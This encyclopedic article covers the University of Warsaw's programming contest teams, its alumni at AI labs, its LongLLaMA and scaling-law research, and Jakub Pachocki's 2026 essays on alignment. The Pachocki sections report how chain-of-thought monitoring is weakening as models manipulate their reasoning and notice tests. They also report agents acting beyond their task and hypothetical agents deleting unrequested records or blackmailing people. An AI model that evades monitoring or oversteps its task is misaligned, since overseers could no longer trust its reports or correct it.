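# University of Warsaw machine learning research and its alumni at frontier AI labs

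## The faculty and its programming contest teams

The Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Mechanics of the University of Warsaw (MIMUW) is one of Poland's main centres for mathematics and computer science. Its student teams have twice won the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main world contest for university programming teams. Its former students include Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist.

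OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main product is the language model, a program that reads and predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Pachocki and Zaremba both took up the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, long after they had left Warsaw.

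MIMUW has been a separate unit since 1969 and holds the Polish science ministry's top research category, A+, according to the University of Warsaw's *Faculty* page. It is not large, with 1,347 students in November 2024 according to the dean's annual report, the University of Warsaw's *Sprawozdanie Dziekana Wydziału Matematyki, Informatyki i Mechaniki Uniwersytetu Warszawskiego za 2024 rok* (2025). Undergraduates choose mathematics, computer science or bioinformatics, all taught in Polish, and the strongest can take mathematics and computer science together.

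The University of Warsaw has admitted students to a master's degree in machine learning, taught in English, since 2021, long after Pachocki and Zaremba left. The degree covers statistical methods, deep neural networks, reinforcement learning and ways of explaining a model's results, according to the university's *Admissions* page. Of the 46 people who entered in 2024, 35 already had a first degree from MIMUW. The faculty's machine learning groups, best known for the language model LongLLaMA, can therefore recruit students the faculty has taught for years.

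### From school olympiad to World Finals

In 2024 the faculty admitted 100 finalists and prize-winners of the national school olympiads, up from 55 ten years earlier. The 100 made up about a fifth of its new undergraduates, and 41 of them entered the joint programme in mathematics and computer science. Much of what looks like the result of training at Warsaw therefore comes from selection before students enrolled.

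The link between olympiads and university teams goes back to Jan Madey, a professor of software engineering. From 1983 he ran computing classes at science camps for gifted children. In the autumn of 1994 a former colleague emailed Warsaw about an ICPC regional contest in Ghent, and Madey found three volunteers among his former camp pupils. According to an admiring profile in Land of IT Masters' *Hall of Fame of ICPC*, they won despite having almost no time to prepare. At the finals in Nashville they finished between 11th and 18th.

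Madey then brought in Krzysztof Diks, a former student who worked on algorithms. Diks became co-coach in 1998 and chairman of the Polish Olympiad in Informatics in 1999, so for two decades he both oversaw the school competition and trained the university team. According to his profile in Land of IT Masters' *Hall of Fame of ICPC*, he took over as head coach after Madey stepped down in 2019. Filip Wolski moved quickly from school to university contests, winning the International Olympiad in Informatics in 2006 and the ICPC World Finals with the Warsaw team in March 2007.

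Students first compete within the faculty, where 21 teams of three were entering around 2020. The best go on to the Polish championship and then to the Central European regional contest, which sends its top teams to the World Finals. Since 2024, teams have also been able to qualify through a European championship. Former finalists do much of the coaching. Diks credited three of them, Wojciech Nadara, Marcin Smulewicz and Marek Sokołowski, with "invaluable support" for the 2019 team, Science in Poland reported. The same three had come fifth at the 2016 World Finals in Phuket, according to Science in Poland's *UW students with a silver medal in the world finals of collegiate programming*.

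Land of IT Masters reports that the number of candidates per place in computer science jumped from 3 to 40 after the 2003 victory, but this claim warrants some caution. The University of Warsaw reports 6.1 candidates per place for 2024, and none of its figures back to 2014 come near 40, so if there was a spike, it did not last.

In the contest, teams of three students share one computer for five hours, without internet access, and write programs to solve ten or more algorithmic problems. Judges test each program on data the team cannot see and give no credit for partial solutions. The team that solves the most problems wins, and time breaks ties. The problems are hard enough that solving five of twelve earned Warsaw fifth place in Yekaterinburg in 2014, according to Science in Poland's *University of Warsaw students 5th in the Collegiate Programming Contest*. The top twelve teams normally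 win medals, four of each colour, as in the 2015 final, covered in Science in Poland's *Polish team with a medal at the world programming contest*.

Warsaw's result at the latest final, in Baku in September 2025, shows how the tie-break works. According to the ICPC (2025) scoreboard, the team solved seven of twelve problems, at minutes 19, 43, 65, 69, 193, 212 and 226, which add up to 827. Each rejected attempt at a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes. Warsaw had seven of these, six of them on a single problem, which brought its total to 967. Its rejected attempt at a problem it never solved added no time.

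Warsaw came 58th of 139 teams with seven problems solved. Twenty-five teams solved seven, taking places 40 to 64, and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków (42nd) and the University of Wrocław (43rd) ranked above Warsaw because they were faster. One more problem, even in the last minute, would have lifted Warsaw to 39th. A small difference in results could therefore change its place a lot, but Warsaw was clearly short of the medals, since every team in the top twelve solved at least nine problems.

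In 2007 the Warsaw team won against 6,099 teams from 1,756 universities, according to McCloskey (2007) in *Warsaw U Wins World Collegiate Programming Contest*. In 2017 another Warsaw team finished second to ITMO University of St Petersburg, according to Science in Poland's *Students from the University of Warsaw won second place in team programming*. Science in Poland also noted that the 2018 team missed the medals by one place but was the best in its European region, and that the ICPC Foundation gave Diks a lifetime coaching award that year. The delayed 2022 and 2023 finals were held together in Luxor in 2024, and Land of IT Masters' *Bronze medal for Warsaw University in ICPC 2023* (2024) gives the results of both.

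Selected Warsaw results at the World Finals:

| Final | Host city | Place | Medal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Nashville | 11th–18th | none | Land of IT Masters |
| 1998 | Atlanta | 9th | bronze | Land of IT Masters |
| 2001 | Vancouver | 6th | silver | Land of IT Masters |
| 2003 | Beverly Hills | 1st | gold | Land of IT Masters |
| 2007 | Tokyo | 1st | gold | McCloskey |
| 2012 | Warsaw | 2nd | gold | Land of IT Masters |
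| 2014 | Yekaterinburg | 5th | silver | Science in Poland |
| 2015 | Marrakesh | 12th | bronze | Science in Poland |
| 2016 | Phuket | 5th | silver | Science in Poland |
| 2017 | Rapid City | 2nd | gold | Science in Poland |
| 2018 | Beijing | 14th | none | Science in Poland |
| 2019 | Porto | 4th | gold | Science in Poland |
| 2022 | Luxor | 33rd | none | Land of IT Masters |
| 2023 | Luxor | 12th | bronze | Land of IT Masters |
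| 2025 | Baku | 58th | none | ICPC |

After Luxor, Warsaw had won 5 gold, 7 silver and 5 bronze medals in 29 consecutive finals, with all five golds coming between 2003 and 2019. Two poor results in the last few finals do not prove a decline, and the newest team has done well so far. The University of Warsaw (2025) reports that the team solved ten of twelve problems at the Central European contest in late 2025, including one that nobody else solved. It came seventh and took silver at the European championship in February 2026, according to the University of Warsaw (2026). It has a place at the next World Finals, in Dubai. The organisers first planned the event for November 2026, but ICPC now gives the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

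### Pachocki, Zaremba and other graduates

Pachocki followed the standard route almost exactly. He won an olympiad medal in informatics at school, studied computer science at MIMUW, and was on the team that came second at the 2012 World Finals in Warsaw. The same year he won Google Code Jam, then one of the biggest individual contests. He left for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he worked on faster algorithms for graphs and optimisation. This was theoretical computer science, closer to contest problems than to machine learning.

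He joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on the reinforcement learning system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. By the spring of 2024 he was director of research, and lectured to the contestants in Luxor in that role, as Land of IT Masters mentions. He became chief scientist that May, and made his case for limits on AI development after that.

Zaremba started in mathematics. He won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2007, studied at Warsaw and at the École Polytechnique near Paris, and took his doctorate at New York University. His thesis, *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), was about neural networks, and he was already a machine learning researcher when he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. He later worked on safety there. The ICPC program played no part in his career, so the contest teams don't account for everything Warsaw graduates did at OpenAI.

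Author lists confirm a few more names:

- Filip Wolski, the 2006 olympiad winner, is the second author of OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The paper introduced a reinforcement learning method that the company later used to train language models on human feedback.
- Przemysław Dębiak studied computer science at MIMUW and won the TopCoder Open in 2008. He appears with Pachocki and Wolski among the authors of *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on its game-playing system.
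- Marcin Andrychowicz did research on cryptography at Warsaw before he turned to machine learning. He is the first author of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an OpenAI paper about learning from failed attempts.

Two other Poles at OpenAI are often listed with the Warsaw alumni, though they studied elsewhere. Szymon Sidor, who also co-wrote the Dota 2 paper, took a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Łukasz Kaiser studied in Wrocław and took his doctorate in Aachen. He co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer design used in today's language models.

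This list is short and leaves out the contestants who went elsewhere. Warsaw has sent about three students a year to the World Finals for three decades, and most of them did not go to a frontier lab. Marek Cygan, for example, who won with Wolski in Tokyo, stayed in Warsaw and now directs a machine learning and robotics programme at the faculty.

### AI systems in the same contests

For most of this period only people could solve contest problems, but that changed within about two months in 2025. On 16 July Dębiak won the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where contestants improve a program's score on a problem that has no known perfect answer. The University of Warsaw (2025) reported that he also beat a system entered by OpenAI, which was sponsoring the event. The faculty's list of achievements, on the University of Warsaw's *Successes* page, calls it "a huge surprise" that the winner was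 human.

The World Finals in Baku followed in September. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved eleven of the twelve problems, and Warsaw's students solved seven. OpenAI announced that its models had solved all twelve within the five hours, and Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved ten. Gemini's ten included problem C, which no human team solved; the ICPC scoreboard shows four attempts. Against the human ranking, OpenAI's system would have come first and Gemini second.

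Students and models do not compete under quite the same conditions. Three students share one keyboard, while a company can run many copies of a model at once and pick the best answer, and neither company said how much its run cost. These differences concern efficiency and are not evidence that the problems need a kind of reasoning that machines lack.

The contest still works for comparing students, since they all face the same time limit and the same ban on outside help, and it still identifies people who think quickly and accurately about algorithms. But that skill is now a weaker sign that someone will be useful in a lab. When OpenAI hired Pachocki in 2017, no machine could do what he had done in the 2012 final. The company's own models now have that skill, so a medal has to count as a sign of something else, such as the ability to learn a new field quickly. Pachocki's move from graph algorithms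 to reinforcement learning fits that interpretation, though one career is thin evidence for it.

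## Machine learning research at the faculty and the LongLLaMA model

Like Pachocki, the Warsaw theorists Henryk Michalewski, Marek Cygan and Piotr Miłoś moved into machine learning. Michalewski worked on logic and game theory until 2015, and Cygan, one of the 2007 ICPC winners, worked on algorithms. Miłoś published his first reinforcement learning paper in 2017 and was still writing about probability theory in 2019, according to the University of Warsaw's *Publikacje* page. He has written papers with both Michalewski and Cygan. Przemysław Biecek, a statistician, works on ways to explain the predictions of machine learning models.

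Their employers are harder to identify than their research subjects. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) lists Miłoś under the Institute of Mathematics of the Polish Academy of Sciences and IDEAS NCBR, a state-funded AI research company, but not under the University of Warsaw, although the faculty's website carries his publications. It lists Cygan under the university and Nomagic, a company that makes warehouse robots. Biecek divides his time between MIMUW and the Warsaw University of Technology. According to his website, Michalewski has held a post at Warsaw since 2007, most recently as associate professor, but has been on long-term leave since 2016 and now works for Google DeepMind from Oxford.

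Calling their results the faculty's work is a simplification. Most junior authors on the 2025 paper list the University of Warsaw as an affiliation, but senior authors often list an institute or a company as well, or instead.

### Learning to play inside a simulator

An early result came from a collaboration with Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning systems of the time needed the equivalent of weeks of play to learn an Atari video game that people pick up in minutes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) presented a method that cut this to about two hours. Four of the fourteen authors, including Michalewski, gave MIMUW as their affiliation.

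Their system learned a simulator of the game and practised inside it. It first played the real game at random and recorded what happened. A neural network trained on the recordings learned to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action. The playing program practised against these predictions, using the reinforcement learning method that Filip Wolski had co-developed at OpenAI, then played the real game again to collect better recordings. The team ran this loop 15 times. Errors in the predicted frames accumulate, so a practice run usually lasted only 50 steps and started from a real recorded moment. In all, the program took about 102,000 actions in the real game, or 114 minutes of play, and 15.2 million in the simulator.

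The team tested it on 26 games. In more than half of them, Rainbow, a leading method without a simulator, needed at least twice as much real play to reach the same score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. But after other researchers retuned Rainbow for short training, each method was better in 13 games. The simulator also no longer helped at 500,000 actions, by which point a conventional method had caught up, and scores varied a lot from run to run. The general idea continued in DeepMind's MuZero, which combined a learned model with search and reached superhuman scores on Atari, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021).

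### Attention, keys and values

LongLLaMA is a language model with an extended context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The context window of Meta's LLaMA, released in early 2023, was about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages. Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Transformer*, extended it with a small amount of extra training. The three joint first authors, Szymon Tworkowski, Konrad Staniszewski and Mikołaj Pacek, were at the University of Warsaw and IDEAS NCBR. Miłoś and Michalewski were co-authors, as was Yuhuai Wu of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

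A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the current token needs from earlier text, an earlier token's key represents what it has to offer, and its value holds the information to pass on. The layer scores each key by multiplying it with the query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the formula is:

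weight of key *i* = exp(query · key *i*) / sum over all keys *j* of exp(query · key *j*)

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

LongLLaMA stores keys and values from three of its layers (6, 12 and 18 in the smaller version) so that later tokens can use them, whereas LLaMA cannot use keys and values from beyond its window. LongLLaMA's other layers use only nearby text. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *LongLLaMA*, the software splits a long input into windows of up to 2,048 tokens, and the model processes them in order, adding to the store after each one.

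Tworkowski and colleagues had each query in their smaller test models look up only the 128 stored keys that matched it best. For LongLLaMA, they dropped this lookup and had the three layers attend to all the stored keys, because the results barely differed and the code was simpler.

Language models usually encode each token's position in the text, and they tend to fail at positions beyond those used in training. LongLLaMA avoids this by giving every stored key the same position as the first token of the nearby text, so stored keys stay within the familiar range however long the input is. The drawback is that the layers that use these keys can no longer get a stored passage's distance from the position code.

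### Why irrelevant text distracts the model

Storing more text helps little if the weight goes to irrelevant keys. Suppose one stored key is relevant and scores 4, while every irrelevant key scores 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the relevant key's weight among *n* irrelevant ones is 54.6 / (54.6 + *n*). If the relevant key scores 8 instead, its weight is 2,981 / (2,981 + *n*).

| Irrelevant keys | Weight of relevant key, score 4 | Weight of relevant key, score 8 |
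|---|---|---|
| 9 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 99 | 36% | 97% |
| 999 | 5% | 75% |
| 9,999 | 0.5% | 23% |

Each irrelevant key reduces the relevant key's weight only slightly, but together they reduce it a lot. If the number of irrelevant keys grows tenfold, the relevant key's score must rise by about 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10) to keep the same weight.

Tworkowski and colleagues call this the distraction issue. They gave an ordinarily trained transformer passages from several documents at once and measured how much attention weight went to the document it was processing. With *d* documents, that document received about 1/*d* of the weight, no better than an even split. With 64 documents, that would be less than 2%. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to tell documents apart because it rarely requires it to.

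Their remedy is crossbatch training, in which a memory layer processing one passage also has access to the preceding passage of the same document and to passages from unrelated documents. The model is still trained to predict the next token. Putting weight on unrelated text makes its predictions worse, so training adjusts the queries and keys until related text scores higher. In the example, this moves the model from the middle column towards the right-hand one. The idea comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model on examples that belong together and examples that don't.

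The corrections also reach the keys and values of the earlier passages, unlike in the Memorizing Transformer, an earlier design by Wu and others. Without these corrections, the older design fell behind the new one in longer contexts. When the team left the unrelated passages out of training, the new model's predictions got worse as the context grew.

The small test models were trained with as many as 128 passages at a time, but LongLLaMA was trained with far fewer. For the 3-billion-parameter version, half of the training examples came with one unrelated passage and the other half with none. Most of the evidence that the method can handle many unrelated passages therefore comes from models far smaller than LongLLaMA.

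### What LongLLaMA could do

The team started from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA pretrained on 1 trillion tokens with a 2,000-token context. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version on another 10 billion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter version on another 3 billion, both with an 8,000-token context. This added at most 1% to the training data, an amount a university group could handle with computing time donated by Google.

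The best-known result comes from passkey retrieval, in which the model has to find a passkey hidden at a random place in a long text. The smaller LongLLaMA found it 94.5% of the time in texts of 100,000 tokens and 73% of the time at 256,000, which is 32 times its training length. The original OpenLLaMA failed on texts longer than 2,000 tokens. Science in Poland reported the creators' claim that the model could potentially handle texts 64 times longer than ChatGPT could. That ratio is correct if 256,000 tokens is compared with a ChatGPT window of 4,000, the standard size in early 2023, but retrieving a passkey is far easier than following an argument across a book.

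The team also tried few-shot learning, where the prompt contains solved examples and a longer window makes room for more of them. The TREC test asks the model to sort questions into 50 classes, and WebQS asks it to answer factual questions. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Context | TREC, 3B model | TREC, 7B model | WebQS, 3B model | WebQS, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 67.0 | 63.2 | 21.2 | 25.5 |
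| 4,000 tokens | 71.6 | 72.7 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| 6,000 tokens | 72.9 | 74.9 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| 8,000 tokens | 73.3 | 75.9 | 22.4 | 27.7 |

The gains on TREC look large partly because only about 100 examples fit into 2,000 tokens, so some of the 50 classes often had no example. On WebQS, where coverage matters less, accuracy rose by only one or two points.

A fairer test compared the method with ordinary long-context training, using the same 4,000-token length and 1 billion tokens of data for both. On TREC, the new method scored 60.9% and the ordinary one 57.2%. The new method's score rose to 62.5% when the team doubled the context to 8,000 tokens, a length the other model could not use. The extra training did not hurt performance on short tasks, where LongLLaMA's average scores matched OpenLLaMA's.

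The main weakness of the evidence is that the team tested LongLLaMA on practical tasks only up to 8,000 tokens, the length it had been trained on. The only evidence for its performance at 256,000 tokens is the passkey test, which it failed more than a quarter of the time at that length. A much smaller model, with 37 million parameters, scored over 92% with 16 million tokens in its store, but its task was to look up entries in an artificial dictionary. The team expected that storing more than 16 million keys and values would require several machines.

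Distraction remained a problem after crossbatch training. A year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) still described irrelevant text as a cause of poor performance in long contexts in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, and proposed another remedy that uses contrastive learning.

Commercial models have since gone well past 256,000 tokens. xAI's Grok 4 Fast had a window of 2 million tokens (Willison, 2025), about eight times the length of LongLLaMA's longest passkey test. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because a commercial model's window is the most text it accepts, while LongLLaMA has no fixed maximum. LongLLaMA is no longer a practical choice for long documents. Its more lasting contribution is the diagnosis of distraction and a way to reduce it with little compute.

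### Recent papers

Several of the same people later proposed filling each long training example with related documents instead of random ones. Their paper, *Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization*, was presented at a conference in early 2025. Miłoś also co-wrote *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025), which applies contrastive learning to puzzles that normally require search.

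The largest recent study is *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, by Ludziejewski and colleagues, including Cygan and Miłoś. A mixture of experts (MoE) model replaces part of a layer with several alternative networks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them (one, in this study). This saves computation because only a small share of the model's parameters is active for each token. But every expert must be held in memory, so engineers had assumed that the design was a poor choice when memory was limited.

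To test this, the team trained more than 280 models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = a·Ê^δ·N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ê is an adjusted count of experts that levels off when the number of experts is very large, and c is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because Ê also appears in the exponents, the benefit of adding experts depends on model size and the amount of data. Earlier work had found that the benefit shrinks as models grow and rises with more training text.

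Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with fewer active parameters can train on more text within a fixed compute budget. For 10^22 operations, the formula's best ordinary model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. Its best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens. Both are extrapolations, several times larger than any model the team trained.

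In a smaller but more convincing direct test, the team gave models with 1.1 billion total parameters the same training budget. The models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the ordinary model and needed 36% and 61% less computation per token in use, respectively. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests that a model with up to eight experts will beat an ordinary model of the same total size if it trains on the ordinary model's number of tokens multiplied by its own number of experts.

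The formula also predicts limits to this advantage. For a training budget of 10^22 operations, the best number of experts is 4 on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 16 on one with 80. For 10^24 operations, an ordinary model is best on either card. Mixture of experts therefore saves memory only when the training budget is small relative to the memory of the hardware that will run the model.

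Theorists have begun to study such formulas. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites the Warsaw result among earlier empirical work and examines when extra experts mainly change a law's constants rather than its exponents. The Warsaw formula allows both to change, which makes it more likely to fit the data but makes extrapolation riskier.

None of these papers is about AI safety. In a short note, Tworkowski and colleagues acknowledged that longer contexts could worsen existing threats from language models, but argued that their method created no new ones.

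Other people at the university have worked on explaining and testing models. Paweł Struski, a doctoral student whom Biecek co-supervises, lists interpretability and large language models among his interests in his CV (Struski, 2025). Spyridon Mouselinos, whose doctorate Michalewski co-supervised, looked for ways to make models fail. In a 2022 talk listed on IMPAN's *Reinforcement Learning* page, he described a program that rearranged the objects in a picture until a model answered questions about it wrongly. The program easily caused errors in models that had seemed to match human performance. Later that year he spoke about finding biases in programs that write code, according to the University of Warsaw's *Seminarium "Machine Learning"* page. Such research could help people judge whether to trust a model, but it does not deal with systems that pursue goals of their own.

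### From Warsaw to the labs

Michalewski's move to Google is the best documented. He joined in 2019 as a visiting researcher and became a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in 2025. He has worked on every version of the main Gemini models and on AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. He also co-wrote a 2025 *Nature* paper on olympiad-level mathematics, which Google Research lists on its *Pushmeet Kohli* page. Michalewski had already worked on theorem proving in Warsaw before he joined Google, and Miłoś's group there published several papers on using language models to find proofs.

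Michalewski and Łukasz Kaiser supervised Tworkowski's bachelor's thesis. According to his own website, he then worked at Google as a student researcher, with Wu as one of his mentors, and began a doctorate under Miłoś at the Polish Academy of Sciences. Neither these positions nor his studies depended on contest medals. Hugging Face's *Szymon Tworkowski* page shows that in 2024 an account in his name, "szymonxai", was active on the page where xAI had published its Grok-1 model. This suggests that he worked at xAI, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't establish where he works now.

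Wu, by contrast, came from outside the university. He worked at Google and helped found xAI, and he wrote a series of papers with Miłoś's group from 2021 onwards. Miłoś also published research with Tomasz Korbak in 2021 on how simple agents develop a shared language. Korbak later turned to AI safety and worked at the British government's AI Security Institute.

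## Jakub Pachocki's case for limits on AI development

In the year before he called for limits, Pachocki spoke in public mainly about automating AI research. In autumn 2025 he joined Zaremba and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a livestream on the company's plans, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). OpenAI wanted a system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki discussed these goals again with MIT Technology Review in March 2026, in Arnett's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), and on a podcast in April. Chiang's account of the podcast gives both target dates. At the launch of GPT-5.5 he told reporters to expect large gains, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly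 slow"*.

### An Alien Mind

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, a long essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki. He begins by describing how developers make AI models. They repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power instead of designing each ability, then run experiments to find out what the model can do. The results sometimes surprise them. Current methods also improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, so it gets harder to tell how capable models are as they overtake people in more areas.

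Pachocki expects this pace to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. He bases this on internal results that he does not share, so readers of the September essay could not check his claim.

Pachocki sees no reason to assume that a mind made this way follows human principles, and he divides the alignment problem in two. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to do what someone asked of it. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts on them when its instructions are unclear, conflict or don't cover the situation. If a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow database, goal alignment means that the agent works on the database as asked. Value alignment matters when the quickest fix is to delete records that nobody mentioned. Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, because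 pursuing a goal properly means working out the intention behind it. But when he calls alignment research important in the long term, he means value alignment.

The difficulty is generalisation, or how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training didn't cover. Smarter models are given stranger and harder tasks, so they face such situations more often. They also increasingly interact with other AI systems. Pachocki wants them to keep human values whether or not they believe people are watching.

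Developers mostly train for alignment in two ways, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each. One is to build alignment into reinforcement learning. A second AI system usually compares the model's actions with a written set of rules, and the model receives a reward for following them. This works well on average but depends on what the training covered. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task.

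The other way draws on pretraining. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has already learned to imitate. This can fail when reinforcement learning later pushes the model to reach very hard goals. The model can then learn motivated reasoning, where its thoughts still look well-meaning but justify whatever reaches the goal. Pachocki thinks this "likely" happened in recent security incidents with a competitor's model, but he gives no details to support this guess.

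Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he worries that alignment may not improve faster than general intelligence does.

### Why monitoring is getting harder

No good theory predicts how a model will generalise, and Pachocki doubts that researchers will find one soon without help from stronger AI. Developers therefore have to observe how a model generalises, and he considers the ability to do so arguably even more important than the training methods. OpenAI has bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or errors.

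The idea depends on trainers not rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself. If they reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. If they also punished every line that mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to avoid pressure to make it presentable. It also wanted to stop competitors from training models on the text, though Pachocki calls this a secondary reason.

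Even at its best, the method covers only what a model needs to write down. Pachocki says that OpenAI's evaluations now show it becoming less reliable, and he gives three causes:

- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so training pressure reaches text that was meant to stay free of it.
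- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning at all.

Pachocki hopes to repair some of this, for example with monitors that read a network's internal activity as well as its text. He still expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

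### The case for continuing, and OpenAI's own course

Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he describes the present as a narrow window for using the best of them to secure critical infrastructure. Later dangers include engineered pathogens and agents that pursue their own aims by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Defenders will need strong, aligned AI against all of these. He accepts this argument but does not think it justifies racing "at all costs".

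OpenAI's research direction is hard to reconcile with his warning. The company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because, he writes, this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". It has passed up extra work on mathematics to concentrate on this and on automating alignment research. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. But more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

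Pachocki says that the present path leads to greatly speeding up this research, but that this is not the right choice for the field as a whole. His defence is that alignment and capability have advanced together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made early assistants usable and better behaved, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once there were reasoning models. A lab that stopped all capability research might therefore stop finding safety methods as well. The history supports him, but any lab can use the same argument to justify staying ahead, and no lab would slow down if they all used it.

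That is presumably why he looks outside the labs. He wants companies' voluntary policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to grow into widely mandated safety bars, meaning standards of safety that a developer must demonstrate before going further. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and he expects voluntary slowdowns until shared bars exist. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he does not name a result that would trigger this.

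### Perplexity and Intelligence

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed a measure for a shared safety bar. He argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining, and that the measure should therefore track improvements in prediction. As a first step, OpenAI published its own figures, even though they let competitors see where it stands.

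The measure is log-perplexity, the same pretraining loss that the Warsaw scaling study set out to predict. A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives each token a probability before seeing it. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.25, then "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average is 0.77.

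Raising e to that number gives the perplexity, 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) lists the main values from the essay, and the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) gives the figure for an unreleased OpenAI model. The last two columns show the converted values.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
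|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Groundbreaking results in mathematics begin | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

These small steps add up over a text. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the correct continuation of 100 tokens about ten billion times more probable. OpenAI measured these values on its own computer code, so they are weak evidence of how well the models predict other text, such as a novel.

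Written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Perplexity therefore roughly measures the ability Pachocki worried about in September, which a model has before it writes anything a monitor could read.

Pachocki does not know what abilities models will gain next, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects monitoring to weaken further and models to notice more often that someone is testing them. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Later limits would follow in the same way. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's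 safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe.

Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki also doesn't specify the other measurements or who would judge whether a lab has reached the milestone.

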